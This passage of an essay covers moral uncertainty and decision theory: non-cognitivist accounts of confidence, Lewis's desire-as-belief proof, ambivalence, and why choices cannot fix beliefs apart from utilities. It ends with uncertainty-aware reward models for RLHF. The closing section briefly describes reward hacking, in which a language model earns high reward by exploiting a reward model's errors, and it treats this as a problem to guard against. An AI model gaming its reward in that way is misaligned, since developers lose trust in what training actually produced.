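Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, tries to do without the belief. He borrows from Mark Schroeder's work on the older Frege–Geach problem, which is to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences, such as those with "not" or "if", if those words express attitudes. Condemning murder and tolerating murder are different attitudes to the same thing, and it is hard to say why having both would be inconsistent. Schroeder's solution is a general attitude he calls "being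 for". Someone who thinks murder is wrong is for blaming people for it, and someone who thinks it is not wrong is for not blaming them. Holding both views is then inconsistent because blaming and not blaming exclude each other.

Sepielli lets both parts vary by degree. A person's confidence is how strongly they are for blaming an act, and the importance is how severe that blame is to be. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming it mildly, while someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a grave wrong is weakly for blaming it severely. Sepielli argues that any non-cognitivist has to solve the Frege–Geach problem anyway, so an otherwise plausible non-cognitivism can answer Smith without extra work.

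The structure is right, and it has a clear counterpart in a learned system, where one number is attached to another. But Bykvist and Olson (2012) argue in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude* that the outer number can't be confidence, because it behaves like a desire. A person who becomes listless is less strongly for praising charity work than before, but is just as sure that it is right. A utilitarian who is certain that murder is wrong might not be for blaming murderers, if blame makes the world less happy. People can also say that they are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true. On this view, that comparison requires a common scale for the strength of a belief and the strength of an attitude that isn't a belief.

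Schroeder had suggested that beliefs might be cases of being for. Believing that 2 + 2 = 4 would then mean being for proceeding as if it were true, and the comparison would make sense. Bykvist and Olson reply that this extends the problem to beliefs about arithmetic, because a bout of listlessness would then make someone less sure that 2 + 2 = 4.

Their strongest objection concerns the top of the scale. Sepielli needs a maximum, so he takes it from probability theory, where the probability that something or other happens is 1. A person should therefore be for blaming-or-not-blaming to degree 1. But if they are for blaming only to degree 0.8, they favour blaming-or-not-blaming more than blaming, which is like being keener on being happy or unhappy than on being happy.

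The oddity comes from the mathematics, and it would arise for any desire-like state. If the probabilities of a claim and its opposite are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability that one or the other holds is 1, which is higher than both. If two outcomes have utilities of 8 and 2, the utility of getting one or the other is between those values, such as 5 when they are equally likely. No single quantity can follow both rules, because joining alternatives with "or" can raise a probability above those of the parts but averages utilities.

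Other non-cognitivists have tried to explain confidence by something other than the strength of attitudes. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder offered two accounts, one of which treats some moral doubt as hesitation about how to classify a case, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Bykvist and Olson (2017), in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude*, reply that this account has the same problem as earlier ones and that the other has unacceptable implications. The comparison with baldness is strained. Someone who can see every hair on the man's head may still hesitate to call him bald but doesn't think there is anything left to find out, whereas people who agonise over whether to give away their savings usually think there is more to find out.

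Another option is to define confidence by the betting test usually used to measure it. A believer in karma who tells a lie to get ahead is in effect betting that lying isn't wrong. For most people, no payoff depends on whether a moral claim is true, so the bets have to be imaginary. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson, 2020) still describes degrees of confidence as a difficult challenge for non-cognitivists. Even on the betting account, a single number isn't enough, because confidence is defined by how a person would choose across many different stakes, and the strength of one desire can't record that.

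### Lewis on desire as belief

If a desire can't play the role of a belief, perhaps the reverse is possible. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis proved that the simplest version of this idea, that wanting something to a certain degree is the same as believing to that degree that it is good, conflicts with standard decision theory.

Take the simple case in which things are either good, with a value of 1, or not, with a value of 0. Let *A* be the claim that the canteen serves the shrimp-free menu today, and *G* the claim that serving it would be good. The proposal is that the assistant's desire for *A*, written *V*(*A*), always equals its probability for *G*:

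$$V(A)=P(G)$$

In decision theory, *V*(*A*) is the average value of all the ways *A* could be true, each weighted by the probability the assistant assigns it given *A*. Evidence changes these probabilities but not the value of each fully described outcome.

Suppose the assistant doesn't yet know which menu the kitchen has chosen, and thinks *A* and *G* each have a probability of 0.5, independently. There are four equally likely cases, and *V*(*A*) and *P*(*G*) are both 0.5. The assistant then learns only that at least one of the two claims is true. This rules out the case in which both are false. *G* is true in two of the three remaining cases, so *P*(*G*) rises to about 0.67. But both cases in which *A* is true remain equally likely, so *V*(*A*), the desire for *A*, stays at 0.5 and no longer equals the belief in *G*.

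The choice of numbers makes no difference. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(G\mid A\text{ or }G)=\frac{P(G)}{P(A\text{ or }G)}$$

which is larger than *P*(*G*) unless *G* was already impossible or "*A* or *G*" already certain. Meanwhile *V*(*A*) can't move, because the evidence rules out no way for *A* to be true. An agent who updates by Bayes' rule can therefore keep the equation only in trivial cases. Grading the goodness of things doesn't help. If the shrimp-free menu is worth 100 when *G* is true, the proposal becomes *V*(*A*) = 100 × *P*(*G*), and the same evidence breaks it.

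Lewis's result doesn't undermine the canteen arithmetic, even though the last equation also has the form of confidence times importance. The main reply to Lewis shows that the belief matching a desire should be conditional, which here means how likely the menu is to be good, supposing that the canteen serves it.

$$V(A)=P(G\mid A)$$

This correction passes the test because the evidence that at least one claim is true changes neither side, and both remain at 0.5 in the example. The correction usually makes no practical difference because the conditional and unconditional probabilities are the same. For example, putting a menu on the board is not evidence about whether shrimp can suffer. The probabilities differ when an action is itself evidence about its value, or when new evidence links the action to its value, as in Lewis's proof.

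The result has worried people who think we should act on our beliefs about what is good. In the slides for *Moral Uncertainty and Desire as Belief*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson writes that he once thought Lewis's arguments showed this position was incoherent, but that he was mistaken. He still rejects the position, because he thinks good people respond to what is actually right rather than to their guesses about it.

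Learned rewards that are to serve as utilities can't in general be updated as unconditional probabilities. This is true even if a developer maps them to the range from 0 to 1 and reads each one as the probability that an outcome is good.

### Doubt as ambivalence

Makins thinks everyone in the debate over Smith has accepted the false premise that desires have only strength and stability. His first example is Plato's Leontius, who passes some corpses outside the walls of Athens. Leontius wants to look and is also disgusted. He covers his eyes, struggles for a while, then runs up to the bodies with his eyes wide open. A single scale from "wants to look" to "wants not to look" would put him near the middle, along with someone who had no interest in corpses.

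Psychologists used such scales to measure attitudes for much of the twentieth century. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed asking about the positive and negative sides separately. Using two scales distinguishes people who feel strongly both ways from people who feel nothing, and Kaplan's method showed that some people evaluate the same thing as both good and bad.

Makins proposes that what others call low moral confidence is this kind of conflict. A person is ambivalent if they have motivating reasons for two incompatible options, and more ambivalent the stronger and more evenly matched those reasons are. One simple way to measure this is to average the two strengths and subtract the difference between them. If Leontius has desires of strength 9 in both directions, he scores 9, and the man with no interest scores 0. Someone with a reason of strength 4 to tell a polite lie and one of strength 3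 against it scores 2.5. Someone with a reason of strength 1 to commit a murder and one of strength 10 against it scores −3.5, and a stronger reason against would lower the score further. So ambivalence depends partly on strength but is a different quantity.

Makins's best example is a student whom Jean-Paul Sartre described. During the war, the student wanted to join the Free French and avenge his brother, but he also felt bound to stay with his mother, who had no other child left. Makins says that "uncertain" is the wrong word for the student, who isn't like someone wondering about tomorrow's weather. He knows he wants both things and is torn between them.

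This is a persuasive description of the student, and probably better than saying that he assigns each option a probability of being right. It is less convincing as a general account of doubt. In the earlier example, one assistant was unsure whether only the diners or only the shrimp mattered, and another was certain that both did. Each has equally strong reasons for and against each menu, so they are equally ambivalent by Makins's definition, but only the first has a doubt that evidence could settle.

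Makins responds to the objection that people might be both ambivalent and uncertain. He says that if moral judgements are not beliefs, they contain no uncertainty for a theory to capture, and the only question is whether ambivalence fits the experience of moral doubt. He would set aside people who divide their confidence between moral theories as rare and found mainly among philosophers. But non-philosophers can also think that shrimp might not matter and want to find out. They may feel no conflict about eating shrimp, yet they would stop if they learned that shrimp do matter.

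### What studies of people can settle

Makins also cites evidence from behaviour. Smith said that a rational person's motivation weakens as their confidence falls, so if ambivalence functions as low confidence, it should weaken motivation too. Studies of diet, smoking and recreational drug use found that attitudes predict behaviour less well the more ambivalent people are. Ambivalence weakens both the link from attitude to intention and the link from intention to action.

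These findings are good evidence that a single favourable-to-unfavourable scale misses something that affects people's behaviour, and they bear directly on ratings collected for a reward model. One annotator might have reasons of strength 8 for a response and 7 against it, while another has a reason of strength 1 for it and none against. The net strength is 1 for both, so a single scale might record the same mark. But if the first annotator's choices follow their attitude less reliably, they will pick the response less consistently, and a Bradley-Terry model will fit a smaller reward gap to their choices. The conflict would shrink the gap even though the response matters much more to this annotator than to the other.

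The studies measured conflict between a favourable and an unfavourable attitude, which doesn't establish that people keep confidence and importance separate in Smith's sense. The example of the two assistants shows that conflict and low confidence can occur without each other. To test the separation directly, researchers would ask each person how sure they are that shrimp suffering counts, and then how much it would count if it did. They would also have to check that confidence predicts how far a person's view moves when they read a new study, while importance predicts how much they would give up for the shrimp if their doubt were removed.

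The question would need careful wording, because "How sure are you?" has at least two meanings. A diner can be sure that they prefer the shrimp but unsure whether it is right to eat them. Sartre's student was certain of his desires but unsure what to do. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to find confidence in the brain. When people choose between snacks and say how sure they are, the most natural interpretation is that they mean how sure they are that they picked the snack they like better. A brain signal that tracked those reports would not necessarily track confidence that a value judgement is correct.

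A clear result on whether people keep confidence and importance separate would affect how much a developer could hope to learn by asking them. People who keep them separate can report both for the developer to store, but people who don't may be able to give only the product of the two, however carefully the questions are phrased. Even a clear result would not determine how to build a reward function, because whether a system needs both quantities depends on whether it has to learn, not on how people's minds work.

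## The view that preferences leave the division open

On the third view, people's choices reveal their probabilities and utilities separately only with an extra assumption, because choices fix the product of probability and utility, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. Economists usually observe choices rather than ask people how sure they are, and Ramsey's theorem seems to show that choices alone reveal both a probability function and a utility function. On this view, that result also depends on the extra assumption. The main arguments for the view concern beliefs about facts, such as whether a patient will recover. Applying them to confidence in a value requires further argument.

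### A bet on a husband's recovery

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition. She privately thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She would pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

At that price, buying the policy costs her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. Let *p* be her probability that he recovers, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the value to her of an extra dollar if he does and if he doesn't. She is indifferent about buying when

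$$10{,}000\,p\,\gamma_1=90{,}000\,(1-p)\,\gamma_2$$

An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that *p* is 0.9. But the equation also holds for her actual belief of 0.1 if $\gamma_1$ is 81 times $\gamma_2$. She loves her husband, and money would be worth far more to her if they could enjoy it together. A factor of 81 is extreme, but a smaller one would also mislead the observer. If money mattered nine times as much to her with a healthy husband, she would make the same bet if she thought his chances were even.

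Paying her for accuracy doesn't help. Suppose a researcher asks for her probability and offers a fee, minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error. Losing a dollar hurts her 81 times as much if her husband recovers as it does if he doesn't, so she reports 0.9 to reduce the penalty she would face if he recovers.

The same substitution works for any set of bets. Suppose a person's belief gives each state of the world *s* the probability μ(*s*), and $u_s$ is their utility function for outcomes in that state. Take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that rules out none of the states, and rescale the utilities:

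$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

Probability times utility is now the same as before in every state, so each bet's expected utility is unchanged. Even a complete record of the person's preferences between bets could not show which belief they hold.

Derivatives traders make this substitution on purpose. They price contracts with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which are higher than the real ones for states where an extra dollar is worth more. The wife's 0.9 is this kind of probability.

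### Savage's assumption

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that preferences among acts determine a unique probability function if they meet certain axioms. An act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the two axioms that matter most here. Under the first, a person ranks outcomes the same way whichever state is actual. Under the second, someone who would rather stake one prize on rain than on snow would also rather stake any other prize on rain.

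The wife's choices satisfy both axioms. She prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers, and the size of the prize doesn't change which outcome she would rather bet on. The axioms guarantee that her choices fit some belief combined with a utility function that is the same in every state. In her case, the belief is 0.9 and money has equal value in both states. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that calling this description the correct one out of infinitely many requires a separate assumption. Savage's probability is unique only because he makes that assumption. He acknowledged the difficulty in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, saying he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

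Describing outcomes more fully is a difficult way to avoid the assumption. If lemonade is better on hot days, the outcome can be "lemonade in hot weather" instead of "lemonade". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that provides lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. In the wife's case, there would have to be a policy that pays her $100,000 to spend with a healthy husband if he stays paralysed. It's hard to see how she could have a preference about that, or what anyone would learn from it.

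Some theorists have replied that the choice between versions of the wife's beliefs and utilities doesn't matter, since every version predicts the same bets. That is a good reply if the only aim is to predict bets, but the choice matters when someone needs to know what she believes. Suppose her husband's employer relies on her opinion of his chance of recovery, and will extend his contract only if that chance is above 80 per cent. If the employer infers from her insurance choices that she puts it at 90 per cent, it will extend the contract, even though she thinks recovery is unlikely.

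### Moving value into probability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't use Savage's imaginary acts. In their theory, people have preferences between propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends", and each proposition keeps the probability the person actually gives it. A proposition's value is the same weighted average that Lewis used in his proof about desire and belief. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two theories, favours Jeffrey and Bolker's partly because it doesn't require people to rank imaginary acts, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

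The theory makes weaker assumptions about people's preferences, and less can be inferred from them. Each event *A* has a probability *P*(*A*) and a value *V*(*A*), and *Q*(*A*) is their product. If events *A* and *B* can't both happen, then *P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) and *Q*(*A* or *B*) = *Q*(*A*) + *Q*(*B*). We can therefore draw each event as an arrow, with *P* as its horizontal length and *Q* as its vertical length. The arrow's slope is the event's value, so a person prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope.

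Stretching or tilting the whole picture can change every arrow and still leave the steeper ones steeper. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, states Bolker's theorem about which changes do this. A new pair represents the same preferences exactly when

$$Q'=aQ+bP,\qquad P'=cQ+dP,\qquad ad-bc>0$$

as long as every possible event still has a positive probability and the probabilities still add up to 1. The constants *a* and *b* allow the usual changes in the unit and zero of utility. The constant *c* is new, and it moves some of an event's value into its probability. The new value is

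$$V'=\frac{aV+b}{cV+d}$$

which rises whenever *V* rises, because its derivative is $(ad-bc)/(cV+d)^2$. The ranking therefore stays the same.

Suppose a traveller has to go left or right and doesn't know which of two worlds they are in. In one, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller hasn't decided which way to go and gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 0.25. The table shows what happens if *Q* stays the same and *P* becomes *P* + 0.4*Q*.

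| Event | *P* | *V* | *Q* | New *P* | New *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Right, badlands | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.15 | −1.67 |
| Left, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.20 | −0.63 |
| Right, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The traveller goes left with either set of numbers. With the original numbers, going left is worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25. With the new ones, going left is worth 0.125/0.55, or about 0.23, and going right is worth about −0.28.

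The beliefs are very different, though. The traveller originally thought that the choice of path was no evidence about which world they were in. On the new numbers, the chance of being in the world with the golden city is 64 per cent if they go left and 33 per cent if they go right. Subtracting 0.4*Q* instead of adding it would also preserve every preference, but would make the badlands more probable than the city. So preferences may not even determine which of two events a person thinks is more likely.

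The obvious objection is that choosing a path can't change where a city is. If we know the traveller thinks the path and the world are independent, we can reject the new numbers, because in this example independence rules out every value of *c* except zero. Savage's theory requires a similar independence between acts and states. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that requiring independence means assuming something about a person's beliefs before inferring them from preferences.

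There are also limits on how much probabilities can change. If the average value of everything that might happen is zero, as it is for the traveller, an event's new probability is its old one multiplied by 1 + *cV*. Events of average value therefore keep their probabilities, so each of the traveller's two worlds still has a probability of 0.5. Values in this example run from −1 to 1, so *c* must be between −1 and 1 to keep every probability positive. If values had no limit in either direction, only *c* = 0 would work and the probabilities would be unique. But Broome finds it unclear what, in ordinary terms, would have to be special about someone's preferences for this to be so.

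An agent can have an expected value for every event without having an underlying utility function that those values are expectations of. This is closer to how people seem to think, since comparing two events is fairly easy and comparing two complete descriptions of the universe is almost impossible. The stronger conclusion, that people's beliefs and desires are really coordinates that anyone may rotate, would be a mistake.

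### Evidence that could settle the division

Ordinary updating isn't enough to tell the two descriptions apart, even though new evidence made the canteen assistant's equal products unequal. If the traveller learns that the left path leads to the swamp, going right is the better choice under both sets of numbers. This follows from the theorem, which preserves the ranking of "left, swamp" and "right, village" along with all the others.

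The same is true of the wife. Suppose a medical test multiplies the odds of recovery by ten. If her belief was 0.1 and money is worth 81 times as much to her after a recovery, the odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9, and multiplying by 81 gives 90. If her belief was 0.9 and money is worth the same to her either way, the odds rise from 9 to 90, so her next bet will be the same in both cases.

The canteen case gave a different result because the diners' pleasure had the same expected worth whether or not shrimp suffering counted. Suppose an observer raises the assistant's confidence that shrimp suffering counts from 0.09 to 0.9 and cuts its importance from 100 to 10. To preserve all the assistant's preferences, the observer must also make the diners' pleasure worth 0.9 if shrimp suffering counts and 81.9 if it doesn't. With those changes, the assistant chooses the same menus after any study. The argument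 from learning is therefore sound only if we assume, much as Savage does, that something has a value that doesn't depend on the answer.

The beliefs do differ in how often they lead a person to expect good news. If a test is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the husband will recover, someone who puts his chance of recovery at 0.1 should expect a favourable result 18 per cent of the time, and someone who puts it at 0.9 should expect one 82 per cent of the time. Methods that track how people's choices vary as they receive information can use this difference, though Tsakas warns that one of them, by Jay Lu, may need a great many observations.

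In Tsakas's own method, the wife bets on something she has no stake in. Suppose her husband is eligible for a drug trial, with equal chances of getting the drug or a placebo. Neither of them knows which he will get, and he doesn't know that he is in a trial. Once she knows whether he recovers, she doesn't care which one he took. A researcher can therefore offer her one bet on the placebo that counts only if he recovers, and another that counts only if he doesn't. Within each bet, money has the same value to her whether she wins or loses, so the factor of 81 cancels.

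Say her bets imply a 25 per cent chance that he took the placebo if he recovers, and 56.25 per cent if he doesn't. The overall chance of a placebo is 50 per cent, so if *x* is her overall probability that he recovers,

$$0.25x+0.5625(1-x)=0.5$$

and *x* is 0.2. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, which is what she believed about his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial.

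This works only if she believes the drug makes a difference, because otherwise her two bets would be the same and *x* could be anything. It also fails if the drug has side effects she cares about. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. Here, the very implausible assumption that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers is replaced with the plausible one that she doesn't care which pill he took.

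Another reply is that probability is more basic than preference. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that degrees of belief should follow the laws of probability for the sake of accuracy, whatever the person prefers. If beliefs have their own standards, there is less reason to expect preferences to reveal what a person believes. But the laws alone don't rule out either of the traveller's two sets of probabilities, since both obey them.

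Settling the division takes further information about what the person believes. Joyce suggests adding people's judgements about which of two things is more likely, and one such judgement would be enough for the traveller. If they judge "left, golden city" and "right, badlands" equally likely, *c* has to be zero. Economists who accept only choices as evidence can't use these judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

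I think the replies refute the claim that nobody could ever find out what the wife believes, but they don't successfully defend the idea that her ordinary choices already show it.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have the same problem on a larger scale. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning on recovering people's preferences from sequences of choices. What a person does depends on their reward, their beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much they discount the future. Observed behaviour can't determine all three. For someone with three available actions in each of ten situations, 20 numbers describe the behaviour completely, but Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns to infer from them.

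Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. An observer who assumed this about the wife, and knew that one patient in ten recovers, would correctly infer that money matters 81 times as much to her if her husband is well. If she were wrong about his chances, the observer would treat her mistake as part of her values. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which don't model beliefs, implicitly make the same assumption.

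The opposite approach is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. The reward is more obvious here than in most activities, since a server plausibly gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the players' choices reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. The researchers who studied these players attributed their suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs.

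Even an observer who knows a person's beliefs and discount factor can't recover a unique reward. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *p* the probability of each next situation *s′*, and δ the discount factor. For any function *h* of the situation, the reward

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\delta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour as *r*. The extra terms credit the person in advance for reaching a situation and then charge them when they act in it, so over time the two cancel. But the credit depends on *p*. If the probabilities change and the reward doesn't, the terms no longer cancel and the behaviour can differ. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car might do well in the city where researchers learned its reward and fail on country roads, where traffic moves differently. So an error that makes no difference to any observed choice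 can still matter elsewhere.

### From facts to values

All these beliefs are about facts: whether a man will recover, where a path leads, what a serve will do. None of them is confidence that a value judgement is correct. The probability distribution that Ramachandran and Amir compute over reward functions does not measure that confidence either. It measures an observer's uncertainty about what the expert wants, and the expert may have no doubts.

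The rescaling argument also applies to values, where it is stronger. If we treat "shrimp suffering counts" as a state of the world with a probability of 0.09 and an importance of 100, an observer can replace these numbers with 0.9 and 10 and adjust everything else as before. One could at least imagine a prize worth the same to the wife in both states, but the value of sparing shrimp can't be the same whether or not their suffering counts, because that value is what is in doubt.

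A reward whose value doesn't depend on whether shrimp count could still help to measure confidence separately. If the assistant values a treat for the diners equally either way, it could be offered a choice between a treat if shrimp count and a 9 per cent chance of a treat. Indifference would indicate a confidence of 0.09, and the importance of 100 would not affect the result. However, nobody can settle the bet. Tsakas's method has the same problem because it relies on bets that pay out once the state is known. Both methods can be used to ask hypothetical questions about values, but they can't provide the real stakes that make economists trust choices more than words.

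Bolker's theorem also applies if a person has preferences about whether claims about value are true. Someone might be sorry to learn that shrimp suffering counts, because it would mean people had already done a great deal of harm. The claim would then have a lower value than average, so changing *c* would change the person's confidence in it without changing any of their preferences. Their confidence would stay fixed only if they would be neither pleased nor sorry to learn that the claim was true.

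This is a problem for anyone trying to infer the two quantities from outside. A developer who builds an assistant that stores 0.09 and 100 can read them directly. But a developer who learns a reward only from people's choices can't recover those people's confidence by dividing up the reward, and has to get it from another source.

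## Reward models that report their own uncertainty

A developer who can't extract confidence from a finished reward function can try to record uncertainty while learning it. The reward model then outputs a reward distribution, a probability distribution over the reward a response deserves, instead of one number. A response might score 1 because thousands of similar comparisons support that score, or because the reward model has seen nothing like it and 1 is near the middle of the range. Unlike a single score, a distribution distinguishes these cases.

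Most people who build such models want to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model earns high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail this way, because optimisation shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a hundred responses are all worth 0, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, all of it error. If the errors were much larger for some responses than for others, the top-scoring response would nearly always be one with a large error. A developer who knew which responses were likely to have large errors could discount their scores.

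This doesn't contradict the mean-reward theorem, because the theorem is about the correct average over candidate reward functions, and a fitted score can be far from that average.

### Where the spread comes from

Ensembles are the most common source of a distribution, according to *RewardUQ*. A developer trains several reward models with different random seeds, sometimes on different samples of the comparisons, and uses the variance of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. Training many full models takes a lot of compute, so developers often train only several small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model.

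In one such design, the loss for each head has two extra terms. One penalises the head for moving away from its random initialisation, so the heads continue to differ on responses that the comparisons provide little information about. The other penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which keeps the rewards centred near zero. Comparisons constrain only the difference between rewards, so without this term two heads could agree on every comparison and still appear to disagree because their rewards differed by a constant.

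The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures uncertainty from limited data, since the heads converge where comparisons are plentiful. The Bradley-Terry formula represents a separate uncertainty, the randomness in judges' choices. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, each give or take 0.4. The formula predicts a 0.73 chance that a judge prefers the better one. The reward gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so the chance could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.86. More comparisons would narrow that range without moving 0.73 towards 1, because judges' choices would still vary.

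A Bayesian last layer also measures ignorance, but needs only one network. The reward is a weighted sum of features φ, the few thousand numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and response. The developer starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, with covariance $\Sigma_0$, and updates it on the comparisons. The exact result is awkward to compute, so the usual method, the Laplace approximation, replaces it with a bell curve centred on the best fit:

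$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi,\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\Sigma_0^{-1}+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

Here $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison *i*, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first. Consider a single feature whose weight has a starting variance of 1. A hundred comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 on that feature and $p_i = 0.5$ add 25 to the inverse variance, so the variance falls to 1/26, or about 0.04. If a feature never differs within a comparison, the variance of its weight stays at 1. The calculation treats the features as given, so it doesn't include uncertainty about whether they capture what matters.

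Other designs train the network to output a spread directly. Some predict a mean and a variance for each response, and *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as noise in the judgements. Others use quantile regression to estimate several cut-off points, such as the score that a tenth of ratings fall below. The spread between these points reflects variation in the ratings, from both noisy choices and disagreement between raters, so it can stay wide no matter how many ratings the developer collects.

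*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gets a distribution from a language model's own vocabulary. The language model reads a response with instructions to grade it from 1 to 9. Its probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to add up to 1, form the distribution. Training then raises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response *a* exceeds one drawn for the rejected response *b*:

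$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p_a(i)\sum_{j<i}p_b(j)$$

The paper takes a wide distribution to mean ambiguity, and a distribution with several peaks to mean that annotators disagree. Comparisons alone are weak support for either reading. Suppose people choose *a* over *b* 70 per cent of the time. The formula fits if *b* always gets a 5, while *a* gets a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 4 otherwise. It fits equally well if *a* always gets a 5, while *b* gets a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 6 otherwise. We can't tell from choices between these two responses which one's score varies.

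Comparisons with many different opponents can. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this to study what language models themselves prefer. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked each language model to choose between pairs of them. For each pair they asked 20 times, ten in each order. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a mean μ and a variance σ²:

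$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the language model picks the outcome with the higher mean 92 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it does so only 64 per cent of the time. An outcome with a large variance leads to indecisive choices against many others, so the fit can distinguish it from one that is simply close in value to one other outcome. The researchers fitted a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 parameters in total, to 8,965 pairs. They chose pairs as they went along, favouring those whose outcomes had similar means or few comparisons so far.

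The fitted utilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted which outcome it preferred in 92 per cent of new pairs, against about 50 per cent for a program that answered at random. But the variances come from how a language model's answers change when the researchers repeat a question or swap the options, so they measure choice noise. Mazeika and colleagues also report an "average confidence" of 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o, meaning it gave its more frequent answer about nine times in ten. The random program scores 58.7 per cent on the same measure, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. A language model could choose the same outcome all 20 times and get a small variance while being wrong about which outcome is better.

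### From a distribution to an effective reward

Training with a KL penalty needs one reward per response, so a developer whose reward model outputs a distribution over rewards has to reduce it to a single effective reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives two ways to do this, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

The optimistic derivation starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, which reweights each response by exp(*r*/β). If *r* is uncertain, one can average this weight over the reward distribution *p*, then ask which single reward would have produced the same weight. The answer is

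$$\tilde r_{+}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential grows faster as the reward increases, so high possible rewards affect the average more than low ones. The effective reward is therefore at least as high as the mean, and uncertainty makes a response more attractive. To guard against reward hacking, uncertainty should make a response less attractive.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who replaces *p* with another distribution *Q* to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between *Q* and *p*, so moving far from *p* is expensive. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

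$$\tilde r_{-}=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The solution uses the same step as the KL-penalised policy. Let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, and let $Q^*$ be *p* reweighted by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and divided by *C* so that it adds up to 1. The expression in braces then equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$. The divergence is zero when *Q* equals $Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

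$$\tilde r_{-}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The two results differ only in their signs, and together they are $\pm\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\pm r/\beta}]$. If *p* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{tr}]$ is $\mu t+\sigma^2t^2/2$. Setting *t* to −1/β and multiplying by −β gives

$$\tilde r_{-}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The optimistic version has a plus sign instead.

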